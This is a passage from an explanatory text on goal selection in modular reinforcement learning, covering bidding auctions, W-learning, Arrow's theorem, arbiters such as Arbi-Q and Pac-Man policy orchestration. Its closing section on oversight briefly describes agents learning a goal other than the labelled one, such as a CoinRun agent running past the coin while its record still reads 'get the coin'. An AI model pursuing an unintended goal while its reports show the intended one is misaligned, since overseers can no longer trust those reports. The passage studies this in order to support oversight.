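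*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* (Rosero, Cardozo and Dusparic, 2024) used this method to choose among 42 configurations of a web server, with one module for fast responses and one for low cost. Over eight runs, its average response time was slightly lower than that of an ordinary Q-learning network trained on the sum of the two rewards (0.236 against 0.248), and its cost was slightly higher (0.168 against 0.139). Both differences were well within the variation in the method's results, which was much larger than the ordinary network's because the method kept switching between configurations.

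### Bidding for control

Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, replaced W-values with bids in an auction. Their main example is a robot that feeds cats in a shelter. Each hungry cat is a separate goal, and goals appear and disappear while the robot is working. Every goal has its own module, and control passes between them as follows:

1. Each module outputs a move and a bid between 0 and a maximum bid, β.
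2. The highest bidder controls the agent for the next τ steps, called the bidding interval. If several modules tie, the program picks one of them at random.
3. The program charges for bids by subtracting ρ times the bid from a module's reward. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the bid penalty. Under the Winner-Pays rule, only the winner pays. Under All-Pay, every module pays for its own bid, whether it wins or loses.
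4. After τ steps, the modules bid again.

The modules train at the same time, in competition with one another. Shabadi and Mallik trained them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The bid is part of the action, so a module learns when to bid high the same way it learns where to move.

All the cats present the same kind of problem, so their modules share one network, and each module receives its own cat's position and remaining time as extra input. When a new cat appears, the program adds another copy of the module. The modules also need information about the competing goals, which vary in number. Attention pooling compresses the descriptions of all the goals into a weighted average, so the input has the same length however many goals there are.

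#### Control gain

How much a module should bid depends on its control gain, G. This is the return it expects if it wins the next interval minus the return it expects if it loses:

G = V(win) − V(lose)

Both values include the rewards during the interval and all the rewards expected afterwards, given that the module must keep competing for control. V(lose) assumes that the winner is whichever other module would be worst for this one. Control gain therefore measures urgency. A distant cat with plenty of time left may have a low gain, because the robot can still reach it after serving another cat.

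If a module bids b and has a probability p of winning, its expected return is:

Winner-Pays: V(lose) + p(G − ρb)

All-Pay: V(lose) + pG − ρb

The two rules differ only in that losing modules pay nothing under Winner-Pays. Shabadi and Mallik analyse both rules by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of bidding strategies in which no module can increase its expected return by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium is pure if each module makes a definite bid and mixed if some modules choose their bids at random.

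### Who wins a single round

#### Winner-Pays

Under Winner-Pays, bids are whole numbers. The first theorem applies when ρβ is larger than every module's control gain and the highest gain exceeds the second highest by more than ρ. The module with the highest gain then wins the round in any pure equilibrium.

Suppose the two leading modules have gains of 5 and 3, with ρ = 0.5 and a maximum bid of β = 20. Both conditions hold, because ρβ = 10 is more than 5 and the lead of 2 is more than 0.5. The second module can't benefit from winning with a bid above 6, because a bid of 6 subtracts 0.5 × 6 = 3, its entire gain. The first module can bid 7, a deduction of 3.5, and still keep 1.5. So if the second module were winning, the first could always outbid it and keep a net gain.

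In one equilibrium, the first module bids 6 and the second bids 5. The first module's gain is 5, so after paying 3 it keeps 2. If its gain were 8, the same bids would still be an equilibrium. The theorem ensures that the most urgent module wins, but the winning bid doesn't measure that module's urgency.

The published proof doesn't consider ties, and the theorem can fail when the lead is small. Suppose the gains are 3.7 and 3.1, again with ρ = 0.5. The lead of 0.6 satisfies the condition, but both modules bidding 6 is an equilibrium, in which the first wins only half the time. The first module's expected net gain from the tie is ½ × (3.7 − 3) = 0.35, while bidding 7 would give it 3.7 − 3.5 = 0.2. The second module's expected net gain is 0.05, and it would also do worse with any other bid. The theorem holds if the lead is more than 2ρ, as it is with the gains of 5 and 3.

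#### All-Pay

All-pay auctions are a common model of contests in which losers also pay their bids. *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks* (2022) lists lobbying, research races and political campaigns among their uses. When every bidder knows what winning is worth to the others, there is no pure-strategy equilibrium. If one of two modules made a fixed bid, the other would bid slightly more. The first would then drop to 0 to avoid paying for nothing, the second would lower its bid to save money, and the first could then outbid it.

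The second theorem in Shabadi and Mallik's paper applies when three or more modules compete and each can bid any number in the allowed range. If one module has the highest gain, G₁, another has the second highest, G₂, and all the rest have lower gains, there is a single equilibrium, in which the module with gain G₁ wins with probability 1 − G₂/(2G₁).

With gains of 5, 3 and 1, and ρ = 0.5, the modules bid as follows:

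| Module | Gain | Bid in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | Any amount from 0 to 6, all equally likely |
| Second | 3 | 0 with probability 0.4, otherwise any amount from 0 to 6 |
| Third | 1 | Always 0 |

The first module wins whenever the second bids 0, which happens 40% of the time. In the other 60%, both draw from the same range, so each wins half of those cases. The first module's chance of winning is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, which matches the formula. This chance approaches 1 when the module's gain is far above the others, and is only slightly above one half when the top two gains are nearly equal.

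#### From one round to a whole game

Both theorems describe one round of bidding. Choosing the most urgent goal in every round is greedy, and Shabadi and Mallik do not claim that it maximizes total reward over a game. The theorems also assume that the modules have reached an equilibrium, which training may not achieve.

They also prove a result for a much simpler world, where the robot moves without uncertainty and the goals stay still and have fixed deadlines. A goal's slack is the time left before its deadline minus the time needed to reach it. If a cat is 9 steps away and will leave in 12 steps, its slack is 3. If another module then takes control for τ = 5 steps and brings the robot no closer, only 7 steps will remain for a 9-step trip.

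When one goal is endangered, with a slack between 0 and τ, and every other goal has a slack above τ, the endangered goal has the highest control gain. This requires the penalty for missing a goal to be greater than the largest reward for reaching one. Subject to the conditions above, the endangered goal wins in any pure equilibrium under Winner-Pays, but under All-Pay it is only the most likely winner. It is also the goal that least slack time first, a standard scheduling rule, would select. The result doesn't apply if two goals are endangered at once.

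### Cat Feeder and two Atari games

Shabadi and Mallik tested the auctions in three games. In Cat Feeder, the robot moves around a 30×30 grid where up to eight cats wander at random. A cat leaves if the robot doesn't reach it within 200 steps. The reward is 50 for feeding a cat and −50 for losing one. A game lasts 2,000 steps, and the score is the number of cats fed minus the number lost.

The other two are the Atari games Assault and Air-Raid, in which the player shoots at enemy ships while avoiding their missiles. Each ship was a separate goal, with up to three at a time. The agents received the positions of objects instead of the image on the screen.

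For comparison, Shabadi and Mallik trained deep W-learning and a single PPO policy on the combined reward. In Cat Feeder, they also tried giving the single policy a bonus for approaching the nearest cat or the cat with the least time left. These are the average scores over ten training runs, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Method | Cat Feeder | Assault | Air-Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-Pay | **72.5** (4.2) | **576.6** (43.2) | 3,870 (77) |
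| Winner-Pays | 49.4 (4.2) | 556.1 (29.2) | **3,903** (90) |
| Deep W-learning | −10.3 (2.4) | 310.8 (159.5) | 2,438 (626) |
| Best single policy | −14.2 (41.9) | 358.6 (26.0) | 3,549 (1,170) |

The best single policy in Cat Feeder had a bonus for approaching the nearest cat. Without a bonus, the score was −51.6. Shabadi and Mallik also tested the auctions with more cats than in training, adding copies of the module for up to 14 cats, and the robot continued to perform well.

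Attention pooling doesn't explain the advantage over the single policy. Without it, Winner-Pays scored 51.7 in Cat Feeder, about the same as before. All-Pay fell to 37.7, with a standard deviation of 50.3 between runs.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the bidding. In Assault, the modules usually bid 0, so tie-breaking decided which one took control. Shabadi and Mallik conclude that random control is good enough in that game because the ships don't disappear after a time limit. The advantage over the single policy in Assault must have come mainly from giving each ship its own module and reward, making it easier to learn which shots were useful. The single policy may also have struggled because it saw only one frame at a time, which made it hard to connect a shot with a later hit. In Air-Raid, where it saw four frames, its performance was much closer to that of the auctions.

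The experiments show that the complete system works well but not how much the bids contributed. A useful test in Cat Feeder would have kept the same PPO modules and replaced the auction with a simple rule, such as always serving the cat with the least slack.

The theorems don't explain the scores either. In Cat Feeder, the maximum bid was 6 and the penalty was 0.1 per unit bid, so the highest possible payment was 0.6. The first theorem requires that payment to exceed every control gain, but the difference between feeding a cat and losing it was 100 points. If the training program used these rewards without rescaling them, the condition failed when a cat was about to leave. The All-Pay experiments used a few fixed bid levels, while the second theorem assumes that bids can take any value. The result about deadlines doesn't apply, because the cats moved and the penalty for losing one was no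 greater than the reward for feeding it.

#### Why deep W-learning did badly

Deep W-learning also gave every goal its own module and kept the winning module in control for as many steps as the auctions did. Shabadi and Mallik attribute its low scores to weak W-values. The games are long and the goals are all alike, so the modules have similar Q-values, and losing control briefly changes a module's predicted return very little. The W-networks therefore have only tiny differences to learn from, and their estimates barely distinguish one module from another. In the auction, each module learns its bid directly from the rewards that follow.

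Another possible cause is a difference between two formulas. Humphrys measures a module's loss from the Q-value of the move that module rates highest, whereas the formula printed by Rosero and colleagues uses the Q-value of the move the agent made. After the bunny has gone east, Humphrys's version compares AvoidWolf's prediction of 0.8 with a result of −0.9, while the printed version compares −0.9 with −0.9. With accurate Q-values, the difference in the printed version averages zero for every module. Shabadi and Mallik took their deep W-learning program from Rosero and colleagues. If the program follows the printed formula, its poor results are weak evidence against the original method.

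### Why bids need a cost

With no penalty on bids (ρ = 0), every module with anything to gain would do best by bidding the maximum. Suppose one cat is about to leave and seven others have plenty of time. All eight modules would bid 6, and the urgent cat's module would win only one round in eight on average. In Cat Feeder, removing the penalty did lead all the modules to overbid, and the score fell.

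A penalty that is too high has a similar effect, because modules stop bidding. Under Winner-Pays, the smallest bid above 0 is 1. If ρ = 0.9 and a module would gain 0.6 from control, winning with a bid of 1 brings a penalty of 0.9, which is more than the gain. When every module is in this position, they all bid 0 and the choice is random again. Scores in Cat Feeder also fell when the penalty was too large.

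The number of bid levels matters less. Shabadi and Mallik found that a few levels were enough, but the robot performed poorly with only one, since bids then can't indicate any preference.

In Cat Feeder, bids were mostly low under All-Pay and more evenly spread under Winner-Pays. This fits the theory, because All-Pay charges losing bidders too, so a module that is likely to lose has no reason to bid high. All-Pay also scored higher, even though its theorem gives the most urgent goal only a probability of winning. The two theorems therefore don't predict which rule will work better in a whole game.

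#### A fixed budget of votes

Shelton's *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* describes a different way to prevent inflated claims. Each source of reward gets the same total number of votes to divide among all the states. Votes used in one state are not available in another, so the best strategy is to save them for states where the choice matters and the other sources favor a different action. The agent chooses its action at random, in proportion to the votes.

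The program learns each source's preferences from the returns of different policies, then calculates a Nash equilibrium of votes in which no source could do better by misreporting its rewards. Multiplying all of a source's rewards by ten doesn't give it more votes, so the method avoids W-learning's problem with scale. If a source disappears, the program recalculates the votes without further training.

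Shelton tested this in two small worlds. In one, the first source rewarded the agent for going round a loop on the left, and the second for going round a loop on the right. Both sources used most of their votes in the state where the loops met. There the agent picked a loop at random, then completed it quickly. An agent trained on the sum of the two rewards could have circled one loop forever and ignored the other source.

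### Switching too often

An agent can also waste effort by switching goals before it achieves any of them. If Shelton's agent had mixed the best policies for the two sources equally in every state, it would have spent most of its time wandering around where the loops met.

Humphrys discusses a similar example from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. An animal finds food only in the north and water only in the south. It walks north and starts to eat. As soon as it is slightly less hungry than thirsty, it sets off south, but it is starving again before it gets there.

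Learned losses can reduce this problem, because discounting makes a nearby reward more urgent than a distant one. Suppose eating and drinking each earn a reward of 1, γ = 0.9, food is 2 steps away and water is 20 steps away in the opposite direction. One step the wrong way adds two steps to a trip, so the food module loses 0.9 − 0.9³ = 0.171 if the animal steps towards the water, while the water module loses 0.9¹⁹ − 0.9²¹ = 0.026 if it steps towards the food. The animal would therefore continue to the food unless drinking earned nearly seven times as much as eating.

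The auction also limits switching directly, because the winner keeps control for τ steps. If control alternated after every step, a robot halfway between two cats would move back and forth without reaching either. With a longer interval, it can make substantial progress towards one cat, and the other module's gain may be lower by the next auction.

If the interval is too long, however, the robot can't respond when another cat becomes urgent. Intermediate intervals gave the best scores in both Cat Feeder and Assault. The main experiments used 5 steps in Cat Feeder and 15 in Assault. The right length depends on the game, so the designer has to find it by testing.

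### One urgent goal against many

The auction compares modules one at a time, so it can favour a single urgent goal over several less urgent goals that together matter more. Shabadi and Mallik give the example of one urgent cat in a corner and several less urgent cats in the opposite corner.

Suppose the isolated cat's module has a control gain of 5 and five modules for cats in the other corner each have a gain of 3. Under Winner-Pays, with the penalty and maximum bid used earlier, the isolated cat's module wins. The other five then lose 3 each, or 15 in total, so sending the robot to the group would be worth 10 more overall. Adding up the modules' values would count all five, but the auction's choice depends only on the highest bid.

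The group's modules may also bid less than 3 would justify, because the robot comes to their corner even if a neighbour wins, which gives each module a reason to let another one pay. Control gain doesn't capture this, because it is calculated as if the worst possible rival would win. Shabadi and Mallik suggest letting modules with similar interests combine their urgency, perhaps by majority vote, but they haven't tested this yet.

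## Giving the choice of goal to an arbiter

Sums, W-values and bids all depend on the scale of the modules' rewards, which makes it hard to combine modules from different programmers. An arbiter, a separate component that selects which module acts in each state, can avoid this problem because it doesn't have to use the modules' Q-values.

### Five conditions that no rule can meet

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, based their case for an arbiter on a theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow. They treated the agent as a small society whose members, the modules, disagree about the next move. Simpkins and Isbell list the five conditions that a reasonable rule for ranking the moves should meet:

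- **Any set of modules:** the rule works whatever Q-values the modules have.
- **Unanimity:** if every module prefers the same move, the agent makes it.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the ranking of moves A and B depends only on the modules' preferences between A and B, and not on some third move.
- **Scale invariance:** changing the scale of one module's Q-values never changes the choice.
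- **No dictator:** no module gets its way every time.

If the agent has three or more moves, no rule meets all five.

A third goal for the bunny shows what goes wrong. Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, had programmers write a bunny that also looks for a mate. Suppose its three modules report these Q-values:

| Module | North | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|
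| FindFood | 0.5 | **0.8** | 0.1 |
| AvoidWolf | **0.8** | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| FindMate | 0.2 | 0.4 | **0.7** |

Four simple rules each break a different condition:

| Rule | Choice | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the Q-values | North | Scale invariance |
| Hold a majority vote on each pair of moves | None | Any set of modules |
| Stretch each module's values to run from 0 to 1, then add them up | West | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
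| Always follow AvoidWolf | North | No dictator |

The sums are 1.5 for north, 0.3 for east and 1.4 for west. Multiplying FindFood's values by ten sends the bunny east, and multiplying FindMate's by ten sends it west, although neither change alters any module's ranking of the directions.

Voting uses only the order in which each module ranks the moves, so differences in scale between modules don't matter. But two of the three modules prefer east to north, two prefer north to west, and two prefer west to east, so no move beats both of the others.

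The third rule also ignores scale. After stretching, the totals are 1.57 for north, 1.40 for east and 1.88 for west, so the bunny goes west. Now suppose a wall blocks the way east. The modules' values for north and west stay the same, but the stretched values change, and north beats west by 2 to 1. The bunny now goes north instead of west, only because it can no longer go east, which it wasn't going to do anyway.

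Scale invariance has to cover the zero point as well as the units, or the theorem fails. Nash social welfare, which multiplies the goals' values together, doesn't depend on the units as long as all the values are positive, but it does depend on where zero lies. Suppose one module values move A at 1 and move B at 3, while another values A at 4 and B at 1. The products are 4 for A and 3 for B, so A wins. Adding 1 to both of the second module's values doesn't change its preferences, but the products become 5 for A and 6 for B, so B wins.

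### Which condition to give up

Few designers would give up unanimity. The other four are all candidates, depending on the game.

Voting works if the modules have what economists call single-peaked preferences, where each module has an ideal option and likes others less the further they are from it. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, covers preferences of this kind. In a racing game, for example, three modules might have ideal speeds of 40, 60 and 90. The middle one, 60, wins a majority vote against any other speed, and no module can improve the result for itself by misreporting its ideal. Compass directions, unlike speeds, have no natural order, so this doesn't help the bunny.

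Giving up scale invariance is reasonable if one team writes all the modules and can check that their rewards are on the same scale. Giving up the independence condition allows stretched values, but the agent's behaviour then depends on options it doesn't take, which makes it harder to predict.

Bhat and colleagues preferred to give up the last condition and put a "benevolent dictator" in charge, but they did not specify how it should choose. Simpkins and Isbell supplied an algorithm for making that choice. They note that an arbiter breaks the condition only if the arbiter itself counts as a module. The module that the arbiter picks alone determines the action in the current state, but the arbiter can pick a different module in the next state.

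They add that the other four conditions will still hold. Arrow's theorem doesn't guarantee this. Removing one condition only removes the contradiction, so a designer has to check the others for each algorithm. The two that matter most here hold for an arbiter that always makes the chosen module's top-ranked move. Rescaling a module doesn't change its top-ranked move, and if all the modules rank the same move first, the arbiter must choose it.

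### Arbiters written by hand

An arbiter doesn't have to learn. Programmers of video games often write the rules themselves, and three common designs would look like this for the bunny:

| Design | Example |
|---|---|
| Priority list | Follow AvoidWolf if the wolf is within 3 squares, and FindFood otherwise |
| State machine | Start by foraging. Switch to fleeing when the wolf comes within 2 squares, and back to foraging when it is at least 5 squares away |
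| Utility scores | Score danger as 1 divided by the distance to the wolf, and hunger as the number of steps since the last meal divided by 20. Follow the module with the higher score |

With the priority list, a wolf that hovers between 3 and 4 squares away makes the bunny switch goals on almost every step. The state machine prevents this by using different distances for starting to flee and stopping. Utility scores let the bunny take greater risks as it gets hungrier. With the wolf 2 squares away, danger scores 0.5, so the bunny flees if it last ate 8 steps ago (hunger scores 0.4) but forages if it last ate 12 steps ago (hunger scores 0.6).

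*GRUE* (Gordon, 2005) describes an architecture for game characters that centres on this kind of choice. The characters pick a goal to suit the situation and reconsider it when the situation changes.

Robots use similar arbiters. Lecture slides from MIT (2005) describe a robot that finds a puck and pushes it to a light, with an arbiter choosing among six behaviours such as escaping, avoiding obstacles and heading home. According to the slides, an older design that ranks behaviours in layers makes each behaviour easy to tune, but the priorities become hard to decide as the number of behaviours grows. Six behaviours can be ranked in 720 different orders. In a large game, the designer may find it easier to specify what a good result is and let the arbiter learn which module to follow.

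### How Arbi-Q learns which module to follow

Arbi-Q, the algorithm from Simpkins and Isbell, is a reinforcement learner whose actions are choices of module. It keeps a Q-value for each module m in each state s and repeats four steps:

1. The arbiter chooses a module, usually the one with the highest Q-value in the current state and occasionally one at random.
2. That module looks at its own part of the state and chooses a move, again with some random exploration.
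3. The agent makes the move. The arbiter receives its own reward, and each module receives the reward for its own goal.
4. The arbiter updates its value for the module it chose, and every module updates its value for the move, including modules that the arbiter passed over.

The arbiter learns by Sarsa:

Q(s, m) ← Q(s, m) + α[r + γQ(s′, m′) − Q(s, m)]

This is the usual update with modules in place of moves. Here r is the arbiter's reward, and m′ is the module it chooses in the next state s′. A designer can also train the modules beforehand and leave them fixed while the arbiter learns.

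Simpkins and Isbell call the bunny's overall goal LiveLongProsper. Its reward is 1 for eating, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. In a simplified example from Simpkins, the wolf is between the bunny and the food. Each choice is worth the reward for the bunny's present square plus the reward for the next square multiplied by 0.9. Following FindFood takes the bunny into the wolf, which is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5. Following AvoidWolf keeps it safe, which is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, so the arbiter follows AvoidWolf.

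Multiplying FindFood's rewards by ten doesn't change its recommendation to go through the wolf or the arbiter's two values, 0.5 and 0.95. When the agent added up the Q-values instead, the same change sent the bunny into the wolf.

The arbiter is also less exposed to the illusion of control, because it never uses the modules' own estimates and learns instead from what happens after it follows a module. In the experiments, Arbi-Q performed equally well whether its modules used Sarsa or Q-learning.

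Like W-learning, Arbi-Q can only choose a move that some module ranks first. In the earlier example with two modules, it would never deliberately choose north as a compromise. Simpkins and Isbell list this restriction as the method's first limitation.

### The bunny with mismatched rewards

Simpkins and Isbell compared Arbi-Q with GM-Sarsa, Sprague and Ballard's version of Q-decomposition. They trained each algorithm once with the original rewards and once with all of AvoidWolf's rewards multiplied by ten, as if a different programmer had written that module. At 100 points during training, they paused learning and measured the average score per step over 1,000 games. The score was the same as the arbiter's reward.

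With the original rewards, the two algorithms reached similar scores. After the tenfold change, GM-Sarsa settled at a lower score, while Arbi-Q's score did not drop.

Arbi-Q had an advantage, because its arbiter trained directly on the test score. The rewards suggest that this made little difference in the original version. Adding the modules' rewards together gives the total that GM-Sarsa pursues:

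| Event | Arbiter's reward and test score | Sum of the modules' rewards | Sum with AvoidWolf's rewards ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Meeting the wolf | 0 | −1.1 | −10.1 |
| **Meals needed to make up for one death** | **1** | **1** | **10** |

In the first column, eating is worth 0.5 more than an uneventful step and meeting the wolf is worth 0.5 less. Both differences are 1.1 in the second column. The two columns therefore describe the same goal in different units, which helps explain why the scores are similar.

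In the last column, a death cancels out ten meals. A bunny that pursues this total should keep further from the wolf and eat less, so it will score lower on a test that counts a death as equal to one meal. GM-Sarsa may therefore have scored lower because it learned a goal that nobody intended, rather than because it learned badly. A designer who thought a death was as bad as losing ten meals would prefer the more cautious bunny. The experiment does support the narrower claim that a change inside one module can alter the goal of an agent that adds up values, and that an arbiter with its own reward prevents this.

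#### What the arbiter costs

The arbiter may undo much of the saving in Q-values that modules bring, because its reward can depend on the positions of the bunny, the food and the wolf together:

| Agent | Q-values |
|---|---|
| Two modules, values added up | 5,000 |
| Two modules and an arbiter that tracks the whole state | 5,000 + 15,625 × 2 = 36,250 |
| One ordinary learner | 15,625 × 4 = 62,500 |

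The arbiter's table is half the size of the ordinary learner's because the arbiter chooses between two modules instead of four moves. With four modules, the two tables would be the same size.

An arbiter that tracked only the bunny and the wolf would need 625 × 2 = 1,250 Q-values. It could learn to follow AvoidWolf when the wolf is close, but it couldn't tell when food was near enough to be worth a risk. Simpkins and Isbell say Arbi-Q may be a poor fit for problems where the arbiter needs a large state and the number of moves isn't much greater than the number of modules. They used tables of values in one small world and left neural networks and larger games for later work.

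### Switching between two Pac-Man policies

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, used an arbiter to choose between two policies for playing Pac-Man. One policy tried to score as many points as possible, and the other had learned from examples to leave ghosts alone.

Their maze contains 97 dots and two capsules. Eating a capsule frightens the ghosts for 40 frames, during which the player can eat them for extra points. The researchers chose "don't eat ghosts" as the constraint because it conflicts with getting a high score. The agent had to infer this constraint from 100 demonstration games.

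The demonstrations would ideally come from people. For the experiment, the researchers trained a program with an extra penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, then replaced 3% of its moves with random ones to imitate human error. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. The program could give a weight to each of four events:

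| Event | Reward in the game | Weight learned from the demonstrations, × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +2.84 |
| Eating every dot and winning | +500 | +55.07 |
| Eating a frightened ghost | +200 | −970.59 |
| Hitting any other ghost and losing | −500 | −234.34 |

The game also deducts 1 point per step. The best policy depends only on the relative sizes of the learned weights, which make eating one ghost about four times as bad as losing the game.

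The researchers then trained a policy on each reward. Over 100 games, the policy trained on the game's own rewards averaged 1,675.86 points, and its best game came close to the maximum of about 2,170. The ghost-avoiding policy ate only 0.03 ghosts per game and averaged 1,268.52 points, compared with a maximum of about 1,370 for a game in which no ghosts are eaten.

#### Training the arbiter

The arbiter, which Noothigattu and colleagues call an orchestrator, is a contextual bandit. This kind of learning program takes a description of the situation, picks one of several options and receives a reward for that option only. Here the options are the two policies, and the description consists of a constant 1 and the distance d to the nearest frightened ghost. For each policy, the bandit learns numbers a and b and predicts a reward of a + bd.

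Before each move, the bandit draws plausible values of a and b for each policy at random from its current estimates. It follows the policy whose drawn values give the higher prediction. Early draws vary widely, so the bandit tries both policies, but the draws vary less as it gains experience.

After the move, the bandit learns from this reward:

r = λ(r_C + γV_C(s′)) + (1 − λ)(r_R + γV_R(s′))

C stands for the constraint and R for the game's own rewards. Each bracket contains the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′ under the corresponding policy. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. The bandit should always follow the score policy when λ = 0 and the ghost-avoiding policy when λ = 1.

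Unlike Arbi-Q, this arbiter depends on the scale of the two goals, because its reward adds them. The researchers scaled the learned weights to about the same total size as the game's rewards, which makes the penalty for eating a ghost about 930. Counting only immediate rewards, eating a ghost is worth 200(1 − λ) − 930λ. This is +87 at λ = 0.1 and −252 at λ = 0.4, and it turns negative at about λ = 0.18. The arbiter's formula is also subject to the illusion of control, since each value V is calculated as if its own policy will make every later move.

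#### A sudden change in behaviour

The researchers trained the bandit for 100 games at each of several settings of λ, then tested it for another 100 at each setting. The agent ate many ghosts up to λ = 0.215 but almost none from 0.22 upwards. This threshold is close to the rough figure of 0.18, and the value of later states may explain the difference. The change is probably so abrupt because every ghost carries the same reward and penalty, so they all stop being worth eating at the same point. A designer would therefore have trouble adjusting λ to make the agent eat about half as many ghosts.

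At moderate settings, the bandit learned to follow the score policy until the agent ate a capsule, switch to the ghost-avoiding policy while any ghost was frightened, and then switch back. This makes sense because the agent can break the constraint only when there is a frightened ghost to eat.

Noothigattu and colleagues switched between finished policies so that an observer could see which one was in use at each step. They could instead have combined the goals earlier, by adding the two reward functions or by mixing the demonstrations with games from the score policy, but they did not test whether either method would have scored better. Switching also had little room to raise the score in this game, because the ghost-avoiding policy alone was already within about 100 points of the maximum for an agent that eats no ghosts. It would matter more where demonstrations show what to avoid but give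 little guidance on how to play well.

### Whether one of the policies is ethical

In 2019, the group published a version of the Pac-Man study with a title about teaching AI agents ethical values. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) question whether such an agent can be called "ethical". Metanormative theory is the branch of philosophy that studies what different kinds of standard, such as morality and self-interest, have in common.

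The argument begins with an ordinary learning agent. If the agent's reward represents its own interests, a move with a positive reward is good for it in one respect, and the policy with the highest return is the one it ought to follow, given those interests. Morality is a separate standard with a similar structure, so it needs a separate reward. A policy can be called morally right only when there is such a reward, and "morally right" then means having the highest return under it.

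The ghost-avoiding policy is not based on such a reward. Its learned weights penalize eating ghosts, but they also reward eating dots and winning. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that this mixes morality with self-interest, which gives no principled basis for calling any of the agent's behaviour moral. They add that the researchers seem to imply that the policy is ethical without calling it that.

Suppose two agents never eat a ghost, but one wins the game while the other stands in a corner until it loses. They did equally well by a moral standard concerned only with ghosts, but the winner gets a much higher return under the learned weights. A high return on those weights therefore doesn't show how well an agent respected the constraint.

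This objection concerns only the label and doesn't change the number of ghosts the agent eats. Changing the reward to fit the label could also make the agent play worse. If the designer kept only the penalty for ghosts, the second policy would not be trained to eat dots or stay alive, yet it would control the agent whenever a ghost was frightened. It might be better to keep the mixed reward for training and measure the constraint separately, as the researchers did when they counted ghosts.

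Knoks and Slavkovik also examine agents that rank several ethical values in a fixed lexicographic order. They find these agents easier to describe in moral terms, because each value has its own reward, but object that the order never changes. Most philosophers think that the importance of a reason depends on the situation. A promise to meet a friend for dinner matters less than saving a drowning child, but may outweigh some other consideration in a different situation. An arbiter could avoid this problem because it can change its priorities from state to state, but it would need information about which priority is right in each state.

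### Who sets the arbiter's reward

A learned arbiter is trained to maximise a reward. The main objection to the whole approach is that the designer added an arbiter because it was hard to express several goals as one number, but still has to express the arbiter's reward as one number.

An arbiter trained on a single reward has the same limits as any other agent trained that way. Skalse and Abate showed that, except in special cases, an ordinary reward can't make the arbiter rank policies by maximin or by a lexicographic order. A designer who can write a good reward for the arbiter could also use that reward to train one ordinary agent instead. That agent would have more to learn, but it could make compromise moves that no module ranks first.

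The reward is also easy to get wrong. Under LiveLongProsper, one extra meal makes up for one extra death, although the name suggests a goal for a careful bunny. Over 100 steps, a bunny that eats 10 times and dies twice scores 10 + 0 + 88 × 0.5 = 54, and one that eats 11 times and dies three times scores 11 + 0 + 86 × 0.5 = 54. For one death to offset the gain from ten meals, the designer would have to change the reward for meeting the wolf from 0 to −4.5.

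The best reply is that every selection mechanism depends on a decision about how much a meal matters compared with a death. The modules' Q-values can't supply it, because FindFood's values contain no information about that comparison. When an agent adds up the modules' values, its choice depends on their reward scales, so a programmer who changes one scale can change the weight given to a death without noticing. An arbiter's reward sets that weight in one place, in terms of events in the game, so the weight stays the same if the designer replaces FindFood with another programmer's version.

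Simpkins and Isbell admit that it isn't obvious how to write this reward, and offer two rules of thumb. One is to reward the purpose that the agent's goals serve, which for the bunny is living longer. The other is to think of the reward as the score in a video game. Pac-Man eats dots and avoids ghosts to raise a score that the game already defines.

The second rule works only if the designer wants what the score measures. Noothigattu and colleagues wanted an agent that would give up points to leave ghosts alone, so they couldn't use the score to decide how many points that was worth and had to choose λ by hand. They suggest a future version could learn λ from demonstrations as well. Somebody would still have to choose whose demonstrations to use, and they expect different people in practice to demonstrate different versions of good behaviour.

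## What goal selection implies for controlling a system

People who oversee an agent may want to see which goal it is pursuing, change its set of goals, prevent the task from overriding a safety goal, or switch control to a different goal. Separate modules and an explicit selection mechanism can help with all of these, but only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

### Seeing which goal governs

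If an agent follows one module at a time, a program can record which one. Shabadi and Mallik did this for their auctions, and their videos of the games show the module in control and its goal. They suggest using such records to explain failures and to check whether the agent neglects some of its goals. For example, if a cat left the shelter unfed, the record would show which other cat the robot was serving at the time.

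This works only if a single module determines each move. When the bunny went north as a compromise between food and safety, neither goal alone determined the move, so a record could show at most how much each module contributed to the sum.

Each module must also pursue the goal it is labelled with. In *Goal Modelling for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Leung, Shen and colleagues describe an agent that can fail to do this. The designer draws a diagram of goals and the permitted routes between them, such as getting a green or yellow key and then opening the door of that colour. A higher-level policy selects the next goal from the diagram, and a lower-level policy chooses the moves. During training, the lower-level policy may pick up the yellow key when the selected goal is the green one.

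Their program therefore checks which goal the agent has reached. The lower-level policy earns a reward of 1 only for reaching the selected goal, while the higher-level policy learns from the goal the agent actually reached. The program also tracks the recent success rate for each step in the diagram and uses it to set the share of random moves:

ε = ε_max − (ε_max − ε_min) × success rate

With limits of 1 and 0.05 on the share of random moves, an agent makes 81% of its moves at random when its success rate is 20%, and 24% when its success rate is 80%. An overseer could use the same success rates to judge how far to trust the selector's record.

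But a module can reach its labelled goal throughout training and still have learned a different one. If the CoinRun agent were a module labelled "get the coin", the selector's record would still show "get the coin" as the agent ran past the coin. The record shows which module chose each move, but only separate tests can show what that module has learned to pursue.

### Adding and removing goals

The same auctions provide the best evidence that designers can change an agent's goals without retraining it. In Cat Feeder, the program adds and deletes copies of one module as cats arrive and leave. However, the goals in each game are all of one kind and share one network, so their bids are comparable from the start.

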